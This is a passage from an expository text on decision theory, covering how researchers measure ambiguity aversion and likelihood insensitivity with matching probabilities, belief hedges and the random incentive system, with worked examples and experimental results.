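When the participant considers an event 90% likely, it has a weight of only 0.44 in his choices. A known 90% chance also gets less than its full weight, and a known 57% chance is enough to reach 0.44. A line through the weights for the ambiguous bets has a = 0.79 and b = 0.29, while a line through the matching probabilities has a = 0.57 and b = 0.24. The two pairs differ because of how he treats risk, and matching probabilities remove that effect without requiring an estimate of w.

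Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker assumed that people evaluate known chances by expected utility or prospect theory. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu showed that neither theory is needed to test for ambiguity neutrality. An ambiguity-neutral person treats a bet on E as a bet with a known chance P, so she is comparing two known chances of the same prize. She can be indifferent only if the chances are equal, whatever theory describes her attitude to risk. Her matching probabilities must therefore add up like probabilities and be the same for gains and losses.

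### When the cancellation fails

The algebra holds only if the prize is worth the same in both bets, which it might not be if the event changes what money is worth. Suppose an investor gives a stock market crash a 30% chance, and €20 would be worth one and a half times as much to her after a crash. She is ambiguity-neutral and weights chances in proportion to their size. A bet on the crash is worth 0.3 · 1.5 = 0.45 to her, in units of what €20 is worth without a crash. A lottery that wins with chance p, whether or not there is a crash, is worth p · (0.3 · 1.5 + 0.7) = 1.15 · p. Her matching probability for a crash is therefore 0.45/1.15, or 0.39, although she believes the chance is 0.30.

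The error in b depends on how the researcher calculates it. Her matching probability for no crash is 0.7/1.15, or 0.61, so her matching probabilities for crash and no crash add up to 1. A researcher who uses both bets will correctly find b = 0, because the change in the value of money has the same effect as a change in beliefs. A researcher who assumes P = 0.30 and uses only the crash bet will mistakenly report ambiguity seeking.

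Utility may also differ between known and ambiguous bets. *Source and rank-dependent utility* (Abdellaoui and Zank, 2022) develops a theory in which a person's attitude to ambiguity can take the form of a separate utility for ambiguous bets. Utility then need not cancel, and matching probabilities can depend on the size of the prize. An index measured with €10 might therefore be a poor guide to decisions about €10,000.

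Different payment dates can also distort matching probabilities. If the lottery pays today and the event pays in six months, an impatient person has a reason to prefer the lottery that is unrelated to ambiguity. Someone who values the later prize at 95% of the earlier one, and is otherwise neutral, has m = 0.95 · P, which gives a = 0.05 and b = 0.05. Using complementary events does not remove this effect, because the delay lowers all her matching probabilities. Henkel avoided the problem by playing the lottery when the temperature became known and paying for either option at the same time. This was especially important because Henkel compared events four days away with events eight weeks away, and impatience could otherwise have been mistaken for a stronger reaction to ambiguity. von Gaudecker and colleagues also waited until the next survey, six months later, to spin the wheel that decided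 the lottery.

Participants also have to understand and believe the known chance. According to *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), a matching probability is well defined only if there is an objective notion of pure risk. A participant who suspects that the lottery wins only 90% as often as advertised will need a stated chance of 56% to value it as much as a bet on an event she considers 50% likely. If she is ambiguity-neutral, the researcher will report −0.11 for both b and a. Distrust of the lottery therefore makes her look less ambiguity-averse than she is, while distrust of an urn makes her look more so. If she distrusts both to the same degree, the effects cancel. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu used dice for the known chances, and the Dutch survey explained its lottery as a wheel of fortune in a tutorial that respondents had to complete the first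 time they took part.

Even if everyone trusts a lottery, their choices about it may not show how they treat other known risks. Baillon and colleagues assume that people weight all known chances with the same curve, but they acknowledge that this is only approximately true, for events and prizes that do not arouse strong emotions.

### Does risk aversion explain Ellsberg's choices?

Whelan (2025) argues in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* that people who prefer the urn with known proportions are not avoiding risk by choosing it, even if greater risk simply means a larger variance of the payoff. Many of these people say that they are just avoiding risk. If they were right, matching probabilities might measure risk aversion instead of ambiguity aversion.

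Take a bet that pays 1 or 0, whose chance of winning, q, is itself uncertain and has an average of μ. The variance of the payoff has two parts, the average variance for a given q and the variance caused by not knowing q:

E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q) = (μ − E[q²]) + (E[q²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ)

The terms that depend on how uncertain q is cancel. If the chance of winning is known to be 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.16 in either case, and uncertainty about the chance adds 0.09, so the total is still 0.25. A person who likes high average payoffs and dislikes variance therefore has no reason to prefer the known urn.

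Matching probabilities pass the same test. A participant who judges bets correctly by their mean and variance values an ambiguous bet with an average chance μ of winning a prize the same as a known chance μ of winning that prize. Her matching probability m therefore equals μ, however much she dislikes variance, provided she always prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

The result surprises people because uncertainty about an average usually increases variance. For example, a quantity might have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. If a coin toss instead decides whether its average is 0.2 or 0.8, its variance rises to 0.19. Whelan speculates, without experimental evidence, that people may wrongly apply this intuition to bets that either win or lose, and so overestimate the risk of the unknown urn.

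A mistake of this kind would affect matching probabilities. Suppose a participant values a bet at its mean minus half its variance, and counts the 0.09 from the example twice. She values the ambiguous bet at 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.34 = 0.33, the same as a bet with a known chance of about 45%. The researcher finds b = 0.09 and cannot tell from the choice whether she dislikes ambiguity or has misjudged the variance. But this mistake cannot fully explain attitudes to ambiguity, because it makes every ambiguous bet look worse to a risk-averse person, and people often prefer ambiguous bets when winning is unlikely.

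### Using sure amounts of money

Before matching probabilities became common, researchers often asked how much money for sure was as good as a bet. This amount, c, is the certainty equivalent of the bet. It satisfies U(c) = W(E) · U(x), so

W(E) = U(c) / U(x).

Utility no longer cancels, so a wrong assumption about it can cause large errors. If €20 for sure is as good as a bet that pays €50 when E happens, the weight of E is 0.40 if utility is proportional to money, but 0.48 if utility is money to the power 0.8. To isolate ambiguity, the researcher must then use an estimate of w to convert the weight into a matching probability. The curve for known chances in the example above converts 0.40 to 0.48 and 0.48 to 0.63. If E is an even event, b is 0.04 under the first assumption about utility and −0.27 under the second. The participant's answer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes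 entirely from the assumption about utility.

Estimating a source function also requires knowing what the participant believes. *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) measured this by having 82 students in Rotterdam choose between two ambiguous bets with the same prize. One paid €50 if the temperature on a particular day was below z, and the other if it was above z. When a student is indifferent between the bets, the prizes cancel as they do for matching probabilities, so she must consider the two events equally likely, which makes z the median of her beliefs.

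Abdellaoui and colleagues split the temperature scale at 0°C and asked for the temperatures that divided each side into equally likely halves. Splitting the scale at z instead would have carried any error in z into the later answers. According to them, the 2011 method had this weakness because it used earlier answers in later questions. With the split at 0°C, half of a student's total probability lies between the two temperatures she gives, however likely she considers frost. These two temperatures and the median, obtained from three questions, are enough to fit a distribution of her beliefs.

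The attitudes were harder to estimate than the beliefs. Abdellaoui and colleagues had to compare bets with sure amounts and choose particular formulas for utility and weighting. When they estimated each student's curve separately, the evidence favoured full sensitivity to likelihood, with no difference between temperatures in Rotterdam and New York. When they estimated all the students together, treating individual attitudes as draws from a common distribution, they found more insensitivity and some evidence that the two cities differed. The students made no choices involving known chances, so the weighting curves combine attitudes to risk with attitudes to ambiguity.

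The median error was about three times as large in questions with sure amounts as in questions comparing two bets with the same prize. This suggests that bets are easier to compare when only the chances differ, although the experiment did not measure matching probabilities. Sure amounts are still useful for predicting how much someone would pay for insurance, since that also depends on utility. But using them to measure a and b requires extra estimates that matching probabilities make unnecessary.

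### Strategic answers and how to prevent them

Chained choices can also reward a participant for pretending to like the ambiguous bet. Her answers determine which lotteries she sees next, so she can gain by misreporting if the researcher pays for one of the questions she has seen. Consider an ambiguity-neutral participant who thinks an event has a 30% chance. She answers three questions, each of which halves the interval, and is paid for one chosen at random.

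| | Truthful answers | Strategic answers |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 50% lottery offered; takes the lottery | 50% lottery offered; takes the ambiguous bet |
| Second question | 25% lottery offered; takes the ambiguous bet | 75% lottery offered; takes the lottery |
| Third question | 37.5% lottery offered; takes the lottery | 62.5% lottery offered; takes the lottery |
| Average chance of winning | 39% | 56% |
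| Recorded m | 0.31 | 0.56 |

She gives up a 50% lottery in the first question and gets much better lotteries in the next two. For the opposite event, which she considers 70% likely, her best strategy is to take the ambiguous bet twice and then a lottery with an 87.5% chance. The researcher records a matching probability of 0.81, but truthful answers would have given 0.69. He combines the 0.81 with the matching probability he recorded for the first event and calculates b = −0.38 and a = 0.38, when both should be zero. Strategic answers can therefore make an ambiguity-neutral person look both insensitive and fond of ambiguity.

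A participant can exploit the questions only if she notices how they work, and many people in a short experiment probably don't. The risk that they will is greater in a panel like the Dutch one, where respondents did the same kind of task in up to six surveys.

The remedy is to select the paid question before the participant answers anything. In the Dutch survey, respondents began by starting a random number generator that selected the question, which the screen showed as a meaningless string of characters. If a respondent's answers caused the survey to skip that question, she answered it at the end. Pretending to prefer the index could still change which lotteries she saw, but not which lottery she might be paid for, so her best strategy was to choose the option she preferred every time.

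Selecting the question in advance may also make people less likely to use one paid choice to hedge against another, a problem that *Randomize at your own Risk* examines. Advance selection works only if participants believe the selection is fixed. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, who used lists rather than chained choices, had each student draw an envelope at the start and open it at the end. An envelope is probably more convincing than a code on a screen, but it is harder to use in a survey of thousands of people at home.

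## Computing the two indices when beliefs are unknown

Suppose a participant's matching probability for a rise in a share index is 0.4. She may be ambiguity-neutral and think the index has a 40% chance of rising, or she may think the chance is 50% and dislike ambiguity, with b = 0.2. She may also think the chance is 25% and not dislike ambiguity, if she is insensitive enough. With b = 0 and a = 0.6, her line is m = 0.3 + 0.4 · P, which gives 0.4 at P = 0.25.

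Asking participants what they believe is unreliable. Henkel cites research suggesting that survey respondents say "50%" to mean that they don't know. If an ambiguity-neutral participant bets as though a rise has a 30% chance but says 50%, a researcher who accepts her answer will report b = 0.4.

*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced versions of the two indices that can be computed without knowing people's beliefs. In an experiment that tested them, time pressure raised the insensitivity index a but not the aversion index b.

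### Three events and six bets

The researcher divides the possible outcomes into three events, exactly one of which will occur. In the Dutch survey, for example, €1,000 invested in the stock index could be worth more than €1,100 after six months, less than €950, or something in between. The online appendix to von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) reports historical frequencies of 24%, 28% and 48% for these events, respectively.

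Participants bet on each event and on each pair of events, where a bet on a pair wins if either event happens. This gives six matching probabilities, which the researcher averages separately for single events and pairs:

ms = (m1 + m2 + m3) / 3

mc = (m12 + m13 + m23) / 3

The indices are then

b = 1 − mc − ms

a = 1 − 3 · (mc − ms)

On average, a single event has a probability of 1/3 and a pair has a probability of 2/3. An ambiguity-neutral person's two averages therefore add up to 1 and differ by 1/3. The index b measures how far the sum of a person's averages falls below 1. If a person values pairs and single events equally, the difference is zero and a = 1.

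Both formulas follow from the straight line m = t0 + t1 · P. Averaging it over the single events gives

ms = t0 + t1 · (P1 + P2 + P3) / 3 = t0 + t1/3

Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs count every belief twice:

mc = t0 + t1 · 2 · (P1 + P2 + P3) / 3 = t0 + 2 · t1/3

This is where the beliefs drop out. Whatever the person thinks of each event, the three probabilities must add up to 1. Substituting the two averages into the formulas gives

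1 − mc − ms = 1 − 2 · t0 − t1 = b

1 − 3 · (mc − ms) = 1 − t1 = a

which are the definitions of the indices for a known P.

The person from the earlier examples has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, so her line is m = 0.15 + 0.6 · P. Suppose she gives the three events chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another person with the same attitudes gives them 70%, 20% and 10%.

| The bet wins if | P, first person | m, first person | P, second person | m, second person |
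|---|---|---|---|---|
| event 1 happens | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| event 2 happens | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| event 3 happens | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| event 1 or 2 happens | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| event 1 or 3 happens | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| event 2 or 3 happens | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The two people give different answers to all six questions, but both have ms = 0.35 and mc = 0.55. The formulas give b = 1 − 0.90 = 0.1 and a = 1 − 3 · 0.20 = 0.4 for both.

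Once the researcher has the indices, she can use them to calculate beliefs from the answers. The first person's answer of 0.45 for event 1 implies P = (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.6 = 0.5. This stops working as the insensitivity index *a* approaches 1, because answers that hardly respond to likelihood contain little information about beliefs.

Four answers would be enough. The matching probabilities of event 3 and its opposite, "event 1 or 2", add up to 1 − b, which gives b. The two bets on events 1 and 2 then give t0, which equals m1 + m2 − m12, and a is b + 2 · t0. The two extra answers reduce the influence of errors and provide a check on the line. If the line holds, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite should have the same sum for all three events. In the table, every such sum is 0.90. Even with six answers, a is less precise than b. An error of 0.06 in one answer changes b by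 0.02 but a by the full 0.06.

### When beliefs do not cancel

The derivation assumes that one set of probabilities underlies all six answers. In source theory, Baillon and colleagues call a source uniform if a person's preferences among bets on it depend only on the probabilities of the prizes. These probabilities may be only a mathematical device, not beliefs she would recognise as her own. But if she is neutral towards bets on a stock market crash and averse to equally likely bets on small price movements, no single line describes her, and her indices are averages of different attitudes within one source.

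The derivation also assumes that every event lies on the sloping part of the line. Suppose a football fan with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 bets on her team's result. She gives a win a 60% chance and a draw 40%, and considers defeat impossible. Her matching probabilities are 0.51 for a win and 0.39 for a draw, and they stay the same when the researcher adds defeat to either bet. Her matching probability is 0 for defeat alone and 1 for "win or draw". So ms is 0.30 and mc is 0.63, and the formulas give b = 0.07 and a = 0 instead of b = 0.1 and a = 0.4.

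That zero doesn't reflect the fan's attitudes, because her answers for the three pairs add up to exactly 1 more than her answers for the three single events, whatever she answers for a win and a draw. Anyone who rules out one of the three events will therefore seem perfectly sensitive to likelihood.

Henkel's experiment offers some evidence that the beliefs cancel in practice. Participants bet on two divisions of the same temperature scale. The middle event was a day-to-day change between −1.8°C and 1.8°C in one division, and between −1°C and 1.5°C in the other. The narrower event must be less likely, but the indices should stay the same. The table gives the mean indices for the 113 participants in Henkel's main analysis.

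| Time until the event | a, wide middle event | a, narrow middle event | b, wide middle event | b, narrow middle event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Eight weeks | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The agreement is good, but the test is fairly mild because the boundaries moved by less than a degree. Also, a participant who answered 50% to everything would have the same indices under any division.

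### Belief hedges

*Belief hedges* (2021), by Baillon, Bleichrodt, Li and Wakker, generalises the method. A belief hedge is a set of events for which the unknown beliefs cancel out. Three events and their pairs form one such set.

To compute b, a researcher only needs to include the opposite of every event. The subjective probabilities then average 0.5, and b is 1 − 2 · m̄, where m̄ is the average of all the matching probabilities. Without the opposites, the index also depends on beliefs. For example, a researcher might ask an optimist and a pessimist, both with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, only about good news for investors, namely that €1,000 in the stock index will be worth more than €1,100, more than €1,000, or at least €950.

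| | Beliefs about the three events | Matching probabilities | m̄ | b from these three bets | b with the opposite bets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.39, 0.57, 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The three bets make the optimist look ambiguity seeking and the pessimist strongly averse. If the optimist also owns more shares, the researcher will probably credit this to her attitude to ambiguity, when she owns more because she expects prices to rise. Adding the opposite bets removes the error. The Dutch survey included a bet on a value above €1,000 without its opposite, because it was easy to understand and helped respondents get started. Von Gaudecker and colleagues leave that bet out of these formulas.

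The optimist's and pessimist's six bets still can't measure a. That would require knowing how much more likely one event is than another, and the researcher doesn't know how much probability each person puts between €950 and €1,100. The solution is to replace the unknown probability of an event with its size. If the design divides the possibilities into n basic events, the size ν of an event is the number of basic events it contains, divided by n. With three basic events, a single event has size 1/3 and a pair has size 2/3. The general formula, as Henkel gives it, is

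a = 1 − Cov(m, ν) / Var(ν)

where the covariance and the variance run over all the events in the design. The fraction is the slope of the line that best fits the matching probabilities when one plots them against size. With six bets, Var(ν) is 1/36 and Cov(m, ν) is (mc − ms)/12, so the fraction is 3 · (mc − ms), as before. In the worked example it is 0.0167/0.0278, or 0.6, which again gives a = 0.4.

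Using size in the formula requires only that the probabilities of events of the same size average out to that size. The three events don't have to be equally likely. For example, beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 average 1/3.

The same principle works with more events. With four basic events, the average probability is 1/4 for single events and 3/4 for sets of three. The difference is 1/2, so a is 1 minus twice the difference between the two average matching probabilities. This takes eight bets, and an error in one answer affects a only half as much as it does with three events. But single events become less likely, and so closer to the end of the scale, where a straight line fits people's answers poorly.

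### What "all models" promises

The 2018 paper described its indices as valid under many theories of ambiguity. *Belief hedges* goes further, with "all models" in its title and "all popular ambiguity theories" in its abstract. Henkel lists what this requires of the participant. She must be able to compare any two bets, her preferences must not be circular, and she must prefer a bet whose prizes improve. Every event must have a matching probability. The design also needs enough events, none of them almost impossible or almost certain.

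These requirements are weak. In particular, the participant need not follow expected utility when she knows the probabilities, and she need not treat ambiguity as a two-stage gamble whose first stage determines the probabilities. Researchers who disagree about the right theory can therefore calculate the same indices from the same data.

Even valid indices cancel beliefs only approximately if matching probabilities lie on a curve. Suppose a person's matching probabilities follow the Goldstein–Einhorn curve, which best described the data of Li and colleagues, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Her b is 0 whatever she believes, because her matching probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 1, but her a depends on her beliefs.

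| Beliefs about the three events | a from the six bets |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.49 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 |

Moderately unequal beliefs distort the insensitivity index only a little, but a person who is nearly sure what will happen appears about half as insensitive as someone with the same curve who has no idea. A researcher who compares experts with novices could therefore mistake the experts' confidence for greater sensitivity. This is a reason to choose events that most participants will consider about equally likely, even though the formulas do not require it.

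Valid indices can still vary with the prize. In the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, a person calculates a bet's expected utility for each probability she considers possible. She then applies a function φ to these values and averages the results, which lets bad cases count for more. Suppose she thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and φ(v) = −exp(−v). Raising the prize's utility from 1 to 10 lowers her matching probability from 0.46 to 0.27 and raises b from 0.09 to 0.46.

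### Impossible and unusual values

When answers are between 0 and 1, the formulas can give any b from −1 to 1 and any a from −2 to 4, but not all of these values make sense.

An a above 1 means that single events have higher matching probabilities, on average, than pairs. This conflicts with set-monotonicity, the requirement that an event never has a lower matching probability than an event contained in it. For example, a bet that wins if it rains or snows cannot be worse than one that wins only if it rains. Applying set-monotonicity to each pair and each of its two members gives six inequalities, such as m12 ≥ m1 and m12 ≥ m2. Each pair and each single event appears in two of them, so adding them up gives mc ≥ ms, and a cannot exceed 1.

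In Henkel's experiment, 9 of the 126 participants had a value of *a* above 1 in more than one of the four parts. Henkel excluded them, as preregistered, because almost no decision rule could explain such answers. Including them did not change the results.

Answers can be inconsistent even when a is below 1. Someone who gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for the single events, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the pairs "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3", has a = 0.4, but she values event 1 more than "event 1 or 2". Researchers have to compare the answers one by one to find such violations.

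A negative value of a means that a person over-responds to likelihood, which is not irrational. If her single events average 0.30 and her pairs 0.70, then a = −0.2, but she has not contradicted herself. Models that link ambiguity to weighting curves can accommodate this pattern.

One popular version of the alpha-maxmin model cannot produce a negative a. In the alpha-maxmin model, a person considers a set of possible probabilities and gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. This version assumes that the possible probabilities of every event run from (1 − ε) · P to (1 − ε) · P + ε. The range has width ε, which equals a and cannot be negative. Henkel treats a non-negative a as a necessary condition for explaining insensitivity by sets of probabilities, and nearly all the participants met it.

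However, the condition depends on the shape of the set. Suppose a person thinks each of three events has a chance between 20% and 45%, and judges each bet by its worst case. Her matching probability for a single event is 0.20. For a pair it is 0.55, because the remaining event has at most a 45% chance. This gives a = 1 − 3 · 0.35 = −0.05. So a slightly negative a counts against the ε version, but not against every model in which people hold ranges of probabilities.

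The line must stay between 0 and 1, which also restricts b. It starts at a height of (a − b)/2 near impossibility and ends (a + b)/2 below 1 near certainty. Neither amount can be negative, so b must lie between −a and a. If a = 0.4, for example, b can be at most 0.4, and b can reach −1 or 1 only if a = 1. Two of Henkel's participants chose the ambiguous bet in every row of every list, which gives b = −1 and a = 1. von Gaudecker and colleagues apply the same limits, but their aversion parameter is half of b.

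When they calculated the indices separately for each respondent and survey wave, 37% of the results fell outside the permitted values, and 5% had an a of 1.6 or more. They note that some researchers drop such observations and others keep them. Many of these results must come from errors, since no consistent person has an a above 1. But a b outside its limits is weaker evidence of a mistake. Someone who considers the three events equally likely, and whose matching probability is always P², has matching probabilities of 0.11 for each single event and 0.44 for each pair. Her indices are a = 0 and b = 0.44, which puts b outside the limits implied by the straight line. She is consistent and strongly ambiguity-averse, but a researcher who drops everyone outside the limits will drop her.

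## Paying for one random decision can hide ambiguity aversion

The three-event design needs six matching probabilities from each person, and each takes several choices to measure. Researchers usually pay for only one of these choices, selected at random, which economists call the random incentive system. This costs less than paying for every choice, and it stops winnings from one bet affecting how a participant treats the next. But the random selection is itself a gamble with known odds, and an ambiguity-averse participant can use it to cancel the ambiguity, which makes her answers look ambiguity-neutral.

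### How the hedge works

Suppose a bag holds two chips, each red or blue, in an unknown combination. One question offers a choice between a known 50% chance of a prize and a bet that a chip drawn from the bag will be red. A second question offers the same choice with blue as the winning colour, and a fair coin flip determines which question is paid. If a participant bets on the bag both times, exactly one of her bets wins, whichever chip is drawn. The coin flip has a 50% chance of selecting that bet, so her overall chance of winning is 50% whatever the bag holds.

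Howard Raiffa used this argument against Ellsberg in 1961, pointing out that anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. When an experiment pays for one randomly chosen decision, that random choice serves the same purpose as the coin toss.

Taking the known chance both times also gives her 50%. An averse participant who notices this has no reason to prefer the known chances. If the bag pays slightly more, she should bet on it twice, so the researcher will not see that she is averse.

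### When the answers are truthful

A participant isolates if she treats each question as though it were the only one. She integrates if she treats the whole experiment as one decision and looks for the best combination of answers. A participant who isolates always answers truthfully. If she integrates, whether she answers truthfully depends on when the experimenter draws the paid question and on how she thinks about that draw.

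She may satisfy statewise monotonicity, which means that if she prefers every bet in one list to its counterpart in another, she also prefers a random draw from the first list to one from the second. If she does, and the coin falls first, she judges each bet separately, including its ambiguity, before considering the coin. Or she may satisfy reversal of order, which means she doesn't care whether the coin falls before or after the chip leaves the bag.

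| How she treats the questions | Paid question drawn first | Paid question drawn last |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | truthful | truthful |
| Integration with statewise monotonicity | truthful | not truthful |
| Integration with reversal of order | not truthful | not truthful |

If the bag pays slightly more than the known bets, an ambiguity-averse participant who integrates cannot satisfy both statewise monotonicity and reversal of order. Statewise monotonicity implies that the participant prefers two known bets to two bets on the bag, because they prefer each known bet to its counterpart. Reversal of order implies the opposite preference, because two bets on the bag amount to a 50% chance of the larger prize, while two known bets give a 50% chance of the smaller one.

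Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, therefore recommended drawing the paid question before participants answer and before anyone learns the outcome of the bets. They had some reason to expect this to work, because earlier experiments had found that ambiguity-averse people tend not to combine two stages of chance into one, which reversal of order would require.

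### What hedging would do to both indices

The three-event design offers the same hedge. Whichever event occurs, three of the six bets win: the bet on that event and the bets on the two pairs that contain it. A participant who takes all six bets therefore has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the outcome or her beliefs.

In practice she doesn't face six fixed choices, because the known chance varies from row to row. The effect of integration on b and a then follows from the payment rule. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Assume that the paid question is equally likely to concern any of the six bets, and that its known chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If her matching probability for a bet is m, she receives that bet with probability m, and otherwise a lottery whose average chance of winning is (1 + m)/2. Her chance of winning on that question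 is

m + (1 − m²)/2 if the event happens, and (1 − m²)/2 if it does not.

Averaging over the six questions and rearranging gives

chance of winning = 3/4 − (1/12) · Σ (mi − ti)²

where ti is 1 if bet i turns out to win and 0 if it loses. She does best when her answers are close to the pattern of wins and losses that actually occurs.

The three possible patterns, one per outcome, form the corners of a triangle. The points in the triangle are exactly the sets of answers that follow from one set of probabilities, with m = P for every bet. For any set of answers outside the triangle, the nearest point in the triangle is closer to all three corners. An integrating participant should move her answers to that point however much she dislikes ambiguity, because doing so raises her chance of winning whichever event happens. Her answers then give b = 0 and a = 0. This assumes that she treats the random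 selection as though it came last.

For two complementary events, Baillon, Halevy and Li proved a similar result for a person who considers a range of probabilities and judges by the worst case. Suppose she thinks the first event has a probability between 30% and 60%. Her truthful matching probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40, so b = 0.3. If she integrates and the draw comes last, she reports 0.50 and 0.50, so b = 0. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that someone who follows the statistician Abraham Wald's approach to decisions may have preferences that conflict with subjective expected utility, but always chooses as if she were maximising it.

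A participant may gain little by hedging. Suppose the person with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 considers the three events equally likely. Her truthful answers are 0.35 for single events and 0.55 for pairs, which give her a 63.5% chance of winning. Hedging with answers of 1/3 and 2/3 raises this to 63.9%. With a €20 prize, the difference is worth about 7 cents, and to find it she would have to see six lists of choices as a single bet. Perfect hedging therefore seems unlikely in a long questionnaire.

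High values of a also limit how common perfect hedging can be. A consistent person's a is at most 1, so Henkel's mean of about 0.66 for temperatures eight weeks ahead implies that no more than about a third of those participants had a = 0. The rest could still include people who hedged imperfectly, or who hedged but also drifted towards the middle of the list.

If half of a group hedged perfectly, and the two halves had the same attitudes, both average indices would be half their true size. The distortion would be worse if hedging were more common among people who are good with numbers. A researcher would then find a lower insensitivity index, a, among numerate people and might attribute it to a better understanding of likelihood, even though the difference came from their understanding of the payment rule.

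### An experiment with 10 and 10.20 euros

In *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022), Baillon, Halevy and Li tested whether people use the hedge. Participants saw an open bag with one red and one blue chip, and a closed bag with two chips of unknown colours. A correct bet paid €10 with the open bag and €10.20 with the closed one. Choosing the open bag for both colours meant accepting a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity, which the paper calls strict ambiguity aversion.

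In the control group, each person picked a colour and made one choice between the bags, so there was no random selection to hedge with. Two other groups answered for both colours. In one, a participant rolled a die before anyone answered and put the selected questions into sealed envelopes. In the other, the die roll came after the chips had been drawn from the bags. Two further groups followed the same two procedures with six questions instead of two. In some of the added questions both bags paid €10, and in the others the known bag paid 20 cents more.

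| Group | Participants | Strictly ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 84 | 50.0% |
| Two decisions, paid question drawn first | 87 | 28.7% |
| Two decisions, paid question drawn last | 87 | 25.3% |
| Six decisions, paid question drawn first | 87 | 28.7% |
| Six decisions, paid question drawn last | 89 | 28.1% |

Random payment nearly halved the rate of strict ambiguity aversion. Baillon, Halevy and Li conclude that about half of the averse participants isolated their choices and the other half behaved as if they integrated them. The timing of the draw made no significant difference (p = 0.73 with two decisions), which suggests that the integrating participants satisfied reversal of order. The timing result surprised them because the envelopes followed their own recommendation.

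The follow-up study tested whether it matters when the experimenter fills the unknown bag. In some theories, an ambiguity-averse person acts as though nature chooses the contents to hurt her. A coin toss protects her if the bag is already filled, but not if nature can respond to the result. Two groups made a single decision, and the experimenter filled the bag before or after it. Two other groups answered for both colours, and the experimenter filled their bag only after the paid question was drawn. Under these theories, random payment should then offer no protection, so ambiguity-averse people should show their aversion in their choices.

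Strict aversion was 11 percentage points lower with random payment (p = 0.093), and no pairwise comparison between groups was significant. The plan was to recruit 80 people per group, but pandemic restrictions ended the study early, with 215 people in total. An 11-point drop from a rate of about 42.5% would mean that roughly a quarter of averse participants hedged even when the bag was filled later. With so few people, the true share could be zero or much larger than a quarter.

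### How much could random answers explain?

In the main comparison, participants who choose at random would produce a drop in measured strict aversion even if nobody hedged. A participant in the control group counts as strictly averse if she chooses the known bag once, while the others have to choose it twice. Someone choosing at random has a 50% chance of meeting the first standard and a 25% chance of meeting the second.

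The answers of the groups with two decisions, which *Randomize at your own Risk* breaks down by colour, put a ceiling on this effect.

| Bag chosen for red, then blue | Drawn first | Drawn last |
|---|---|---|
| Known, known | 25 | 22 |
| Known, unknown | 16 | 24 |
| Unknown, known | 9 | 6 |
| Unknown, unknown | 37 | 35 |

Random answers would be spread evenly over the four patterns, so the number of people answering at random can be at most about four times the number who chose the rarest pattern. When the draw came first, nine people chose the rarest pattern, which was the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue, so up to about 36 of the 87 could have answered at random. When the draw came last, six people chose it, so up to about 24 could have.

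If a share r of a group answers at random, the group shows a spurious drop of r/4. That is 10 of the 21 points when the draw came first, 7 of the 25 when it came last, and 8.6 of the 23 for both groups together. The remaining 14 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Random answers could therefore explain a sizeable part of the drop in the main study, but probably not all of it. They could explain most of the 11-point drop in the follow-up.

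Colour preferences create another difficulty. Many participants may have thought blue more likely than red, since 40 people chose the known bag only for red and 15 only for blue. In the control group, someone with these beliefs counts as averse only if she picks red. If everyone in the control group had picked a colour at random, one would expect 43% of them to choose the known bag, the average over the two questions in the other groups. The actual 50% is not significantly higher. But the control group does not seem to have picked at random, since 32 of the 42 people who bet on the unknown bag had picked blue, as one would expect if they were choosing the colour they thought more likely.

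In reply to the worry that participants chose at random, Baillon, Halevy and Li point out that the four patterns are far from equally common (p < 0.01 in each group). This shows that not everyone answered at random, but a minority still could have. Their six-decision groups provide better evidence, because purely random answers would have been inconsistent in 75% of cases and the actual answers were clearly different. But some of the consistency must come from these participants' instructions, which included a worked example and a request to reconsider choices that didn't fit together.

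The coaching also strengthens the case that people were hedging. If careless answers had caused most of the drop, better answers should have brought the rate of strict aversion back towards 50%, but it stayed below 29%. Most of the others in these groups were neutral or weakly averse, and few sought ambiguity. Hedging would produce this pattern, because a hedger takes the unknown bag when it pays more but has no reason to take it when it pays less.

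Direct tests of whether ambiguity-averse people like to randomise have given less support to the hedging explanation. Baillon, Halevy and Li cite one study in which only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse participants liked randomisation, and another in which about half of the participants chose a combination of bets that hedged, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. They criticise the payment schemes in both studies, one of which itself used random payment.

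### A replication without the drop

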